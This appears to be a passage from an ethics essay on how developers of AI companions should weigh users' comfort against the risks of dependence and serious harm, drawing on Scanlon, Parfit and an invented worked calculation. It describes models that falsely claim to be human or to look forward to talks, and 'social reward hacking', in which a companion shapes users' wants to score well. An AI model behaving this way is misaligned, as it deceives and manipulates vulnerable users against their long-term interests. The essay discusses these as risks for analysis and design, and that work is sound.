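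If the developer let its model claim to be human whenever that would comfort a desperate user, no desperate user could trust the claim, including those who most needed to know whether a person had heard them. A developer that weighed each conversation separately would miss this loss. Scanlon accepts that a good principle can have exceptions, such as breaking a promise when that is the only way to help someone in serious need. But if people could break promises whenever doing so would help someone else more, promises would be worthless.

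Fixed limits work badly in cases that nobody foresaw. If a developer caps emotional conversations at an hour a night to prevent dependence, a woman whose husband died that morning could be cut off in the middle of the night. The developer could add an exception for emergencies, but would then have to rely on the model to recognise them.

Finally, the developer could leave emotional benefit out of the decision and consider only harm. Comfort will still influence the product, because customers already ask for warmth and sales teams already want to provide it. The people responsible for safety would also avoid relying on estimates of comfort that their own company has an interest in inflating.

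Suppose a safety team found that a curt model would reduce the number of dependent users from 1,000 to 999. If comfort has no weight, that is reason enough to make the model curt with everyone. A building inspector avoids this problem by asking whether a balcony is safe enough. Whoever set that standard had to weigh the value of balconies against their risks, because banning them would be safer.

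Weighing within fixed limits seems the most defensible of these methods, provided that the limits cover deception and manipulation. A developer that forbids its model to lie rarely has to decide how much a user's enjoyment of a lie should count. In this case, the limits would rule out the claim that the model looks forward to talks. They would still allow an honestly worded evening message, so the developer would have to estimate whether sending it does more good than harm.

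### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Let one unit of well-being be the difference, for one person over one year, between a very good life and a miserable one. A million people use the model. Compared with the warm version, the attached version has three effects:

- 100,000 people gain 0.02 units each from extra comfort.
- 50,000 people lose 0.03 units each because they see less of other people (displacement).
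- 1,000 people lose 0.75 units each through serious harm, such as a breakdown.

comfort = 100,000 × 0.02 = 2,000

displacement = 50,000 × 0.03 = 1,500

serious harm = 1,000 × 0.75 = 750

total = 2,000 − 1,500 − 750 = −250

The developer should therefore keep the warm version, even though the attached one would make twice as many people better off as worse off. Now suppose each comforted user gains 0.03 units instead of 0.02:

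total = 3,000 − 1,500 − 750 = +750

The attached version is now better, although only a factual estimate has changed. The developer may have learned, for example, that the comfort lasts longer than it thought. The attached version becomes the better choice when the gain passes 0.0225 units, but nobody can currently measure the comfort of companion use that precisely.

Finally, suppose the gain is 0.03 units and the developer decides that serious harm should count double:

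total = 3,000 − 1,500 − (2 × 750) = 0

This time the same people suffer the same losses, but the developer has made the moral judgement that a loss matters more when it leaves someone very badly off. Philosophers call this view giving priority to the worst off. The two versions now tie, and the developer could reasonably choose the warm one, because it is easier to make a model more attached later than to take an attached model away from people who love it.

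People who agree about the facts can still disagree about how much weight to give the risks relative to the benefit. Gabriel and colleagues argue that the principles governing AI assistants should come from fair deliberation in society. If so, a developer shouldn't choose that weight privately. It could at least publish the weight it used so that others could object.

The figure for serious harm is also hard to obtain. If researchers gave the attached version to 2,000 randomly chosen users, about as many as took part in Kirk and colleagues' trial, they should expect two cases of serious harm. They would have about a one-in-seven chance of seeing none. A trial of that size can measure common effects such as comfort, but the developer would need other evidence, such as incident reports and clinical records, to estimate rare harms.

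The four methods can give different answers from the same figures. Suppose the gain is 0.03 units, serious harm counts once, and a third of the comfort comes from believing that the model looks forward to conversations.

| Method | Calculation | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Weigh everything | 3,000 − 1,500 − 750 = +750 | Attached version |
| Exclude comfort that rests on deception | 2,000 − 1,500 − 750 = −250 | Warm version |
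| Weigh within fixed limits | None, because the false claim breaks a limit | Warm version, or a third version |
| Leave comfort out | −1,500 − 750 = −2,250 | Warm version |

The third version would send the evening message without the false claim. It would provide less comfort than the attached version but might do less harm, so the developer would have to estimate its effects separately.

### Whether small comforts can outweigh a grave harm

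Many people would object to this calculation whatever the figures were, because no amount of comfort to others compensates a person who has a breakdown. If the developer chose the attached version, 1,000 people would have a terrible year so that 100,000 others could have slightly better evenings.

Scanlon's best-known example raises the same problem. A technician trapped in a television station's transmitter room is getting painful electric shocks, and the station can stop them only by interrupting a football match that a vast audience is watching. Most people think it should help him at once, however many viewers there are. In a 1998 book, Scanlon explained this by refusing to add up different people's complaints. He compared them one at a time, and the technician's is stronger than any single viewer's. By the same reasoning, one user's breakdown would rule out the attached version even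 if it comforted a billion people.

In 2002, Scanlon called the treatment of aggregation, the adding up of different people's gains and losses, the "least satisfactory" part of his book (quoted in Zhang 2024, *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*).

Parfit objected that always refusing small benefits can leave everyone worse off. *Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012) quotes his example of a community of just over a million people. For each person in turn, the community can either give that person an extra year of life or give everyone else an extra minute. Everyone gains one year if it chooses the year every time, but more than a million minutes, or about two years, if it always chooses the minutes.

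A developer also makes many small decisions about tone, so refusing every small comfort could add up to a large loss for its users. But Parfit's argument depends on everyone taking a turn at receiving the year. Serious harm from companion use probably falls repeatedly on the same kinds of people, such as those who are already unwell or alone. They could lose from many decisions that benefit everyone else.

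Fried (2015) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that a principle that never let small benefits to many people justify a risk of serious harm to one would rule out almost all action, because almost everything people do puts someone at some risk. This objection applies more directly to companion use. The principle would also rule out the warm version, since at least one of its million users will probably come to harm. The objection defeats a flat ban on such trade-offs, but it doesn't show that every unit of well-being should count equally.

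Some philosophers try to justify risks to each person separately by considering that person's prospects beforehand. With a gain of 0.03 units, a user who knows nothing about their own chances has a one in ten chance of comfort, a one in twenty chance of displacement and a one in a thousand chance of serious harm:

prospect = (0.1 × 0.03) − (0.05 × 0.03) − (0.001 × 0.75) = +0.00075

The attached version is therefore a slightly favorable bet for each of them. Other philosophers consider the actual outcome, in which 1,000 people have a grave complaint. Steuwer describes both camps but finds this way of dividing the debate unhelpful.

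The appeal to prospects fails if some users clearly face more risk than others. Suppose all 1,000 people who come to serious harm are among 20,000 very isolated users. Each of those users has a 5% chance of losing 0.75 units, an expected loss of 0.0375. Even if they are certain to gain 0.03 units of comfort, the attached version leaves them worse off in expectation, so the developer can't tell them that it took the risk for their benefit.

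Scanlon now says it is a mistake to refuse to add up complaints. On his revised view, someone who objects to a principle has to consider everyone who would lose if the objection succeeded. Suppose a rescuer can save either one stranger on one rock or five on another before the tide covers both. If the lone stranger objects to a principle of saving the five, one of the five has an equally strong reason to want rescue, which balances the stranger's. The other four people's reasons still count against the objection, so the rescuer should save the five.

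This reasoning is straightforward only when everyone stands to lose the same thing. Scanlon knows of no satisfactory general account of when many small burdens outweigh a great one. In the technician's case, he instead argues that a reason counts only if it is relevant to the decision. The station may have promised its viewers an uninterrupted match, and they may even have paid for it, but the technician's pain cancels that obligation, so their disappointment doesn't count, however many of them there are. The number of viewers does matter when the station schedules routine maintenance.

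A developer can use this distinction in the clearest cases. A developer that discovers its model is urging a particular user to hurt himself should intervene at once, even if that makes the model duller for a million people that evening. If it is choosing between two equally safe tones, the number of people who prefer each one matters. The attached version falls between these cases, because the developer can predict serious harm but doesn't know who will suffer it. Scanlon offers no general test of relevance, and concedes that relevance is "broadly speaking a moral question". There are good reasons to let numbers count and to give grave harm extra weight, but no agreement on how much.

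### Users with no better option

Loneliness can cause serious suffering. Nautilus' *What’s Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (2025), an interview with the psychologist Paul Bloom, notes that people with money may be able to afford therapy and people with loving families may have someone to confide in. Someone too ill to leave the house may have neither. *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That’s a Problem* (Bloom, 2025) urges readers to consider what AI companions could offer lonely people, but also warns that the discomfort of loneliness shapes people in ways they may not recognise.

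Giving priority to the worst off can strengthen her claim. Scanlon is inclined to agree with Parfit that there is more reason to relieve someone's pain if they would otherwise be worse off. Suppose that 25,000 of the 100,000 comforted users are in a state as bad as hers, so that their gains count double too. That adds 750 units to the tied calculation:

total = 3,000 + 750 − 1,500 − 1,500 = +750

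A developer that gives double weight to harms suffered by people who are badly off, but not to the comfort they receive, is treating harm as more important than benefit rather than giving priority to the worst off. Many people think harm matters more, but that view needs its own defence.

If an isolated user has no better option for company, that is a strong reason not to give her a cold model or no model at all. But the warm version would already give her a patient listener at any hour. Her isolation supports the attached version only if evening messages or professions of fondness benefit her in a way that patience doesn't. They might, since someone who never hears from anyone may like getting a message. But nobody has tested this, and isolated people may also be the most likely to come to harm.

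Other people's decisions also affect whether she has a better option. If her local council stopped sending a weekly visitor because she had a chatbot, the chatbot would be her best company partly because it had replaced the visitor.

Scanlon's distinction between choosing for oneself and choosing a rule for everyone suggests a compromise in which developers offer evening messages as a setting instead of making them the default. One person might reasonably accept a duty to give up an organ to someone who needs it more, in return for a claim on other people's organs, while another might reasonably refuse. Neither choice justifies imposing the rule on both of them. Similarly, an isolated adult who understands the risks of evening messages might reasonably accept them, but a developer that makes the messages the default accepts those risks on everyone's behalf.

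### Two frameworks applied to the evening message

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *The Code That Binds Us*, propose standards that a relationship between a user and an AI assistant should not violate. They derive them from four values found in good human relationships:

- **Benefit.** There is a presumption against a relationship whose burdens consistently outweigh its benefits.
- **Flourishing.** The relationship should leave people room to grow into who they want to be.
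- **Autonomy.** People should be able to consent freely, with the capacity and the information to do so.
- **Care.** Developers should attend to the needs they encourage users to meet through the product, including when they discontinue it.

These values permit the evening message to the widower under certain conditions. He seems to benefit from it. If he has said that he wants to see more of his son, the developer should check that the messages don't get in the way. He should be able to refuse them, and ticking a box when he signed up is not enough, because he couldn't have known then how he would come to feel. The developer also needs a plan for how it will stop sending nightly messages to a bereaved man.

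Manzini and colleagues also say that developers should not intentionally design an assistant to create emotional dependence, for instance by having it suggest that it missed the user. They consider this especially important for people who were recently bereaved. The assistant's claim that it looks forward to talks is very similar, so the developer should drop it. Manzini and colleagues suggest therapists' professional norms as a possible template, because therapists combine friendliness with emotional distance. They also want developers to balance the risks against the opportunities, so their approach amounts to weighing the two within limits, such as the rule against designing for dependence.

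Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that, over a long relationship, a model can change both what users want and how they judge the model. Developers usually align a model by specifying what people want and then asking them whether the model provides it, which works best if people's wants are stable and independent of the model. Socioaffective alignment means making a model serve people's goals while taking into account how it influences them.

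One risk is "social reward hacking", in which a model uses social cues to shape users' preferences or perceptions to score well in the short term, while harming their long-term well-being. The term comes from a standard worry about AI systems that pursue a score in unintended ways, such as a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more to clean. A companion could similarly learn to make people want what it is good at providing.

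Kirk and colleagues are most concerned about three conflicts within a person's life, and the evening message could involve all of them. The widower may enjoy the message tonight but be better off next year if he learns to contact people himself. After three months, he may want it because it helps him or because he has become used to waiting for it. And it may arrive when his sister usually rings. The researchers connect these conflicts to three psychological needs: competence, autonomy and relatedness (the sense of belonging with others).

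A developer that followed this approach would compare attached users' high ratings with the goals those users started with and with how they felt after a break from the messages. If the widower had agreed to share the information, the developer could also tell him whether he was calling his son less often than before the messages started.

The two approaches overlap, and Iason Gabriel helped to write both papers. But they may lead to different conclusions if the widower renews his consent every month and is perfectly content, but has gradually stopped wanting to see his son. Someone applying Manzini and colleagues' values might conclude that he has exercised his autonomy, though they would still have reason to doubt that he is flourishing. Kirk and colleagues would investigate the change in what he wants, because the messages may have caused it. They admit that it is difficult to distinguish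 a legitimate change of preference from undue influence, so their approach could detect the change without showing whether it was bad.

Manzini and colleagues pay more attention to what the company owes users, particularly if it withdraws a product they depend on. They also consider people outside the relationship. A companion might make a father happier but still be inappropriate if he neglected a child who needed him. The worked example omits the child's loss because it counts only users. Manzini and colleagues acknowledge, though, that standards for human relationships may not suit someone who wants an AI because it isn't human. They don't rank their four values, so when a user's benefit conflicts with his flourishing, the developer has to decide which matters more.

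Neither framework gives a rate for trading comfort against harm, so neither can replace the calculation. The four values are more useful before release, when the developer is deciding what to rule out. After release, socioaffective alignment is more useful for judging whether the 0.03 units of comfort are a real gain or only a high score from people who have learned to wait for a message. On current evidence, the developer should drop the false claim and offer evening messages only as an optional setting that expires.
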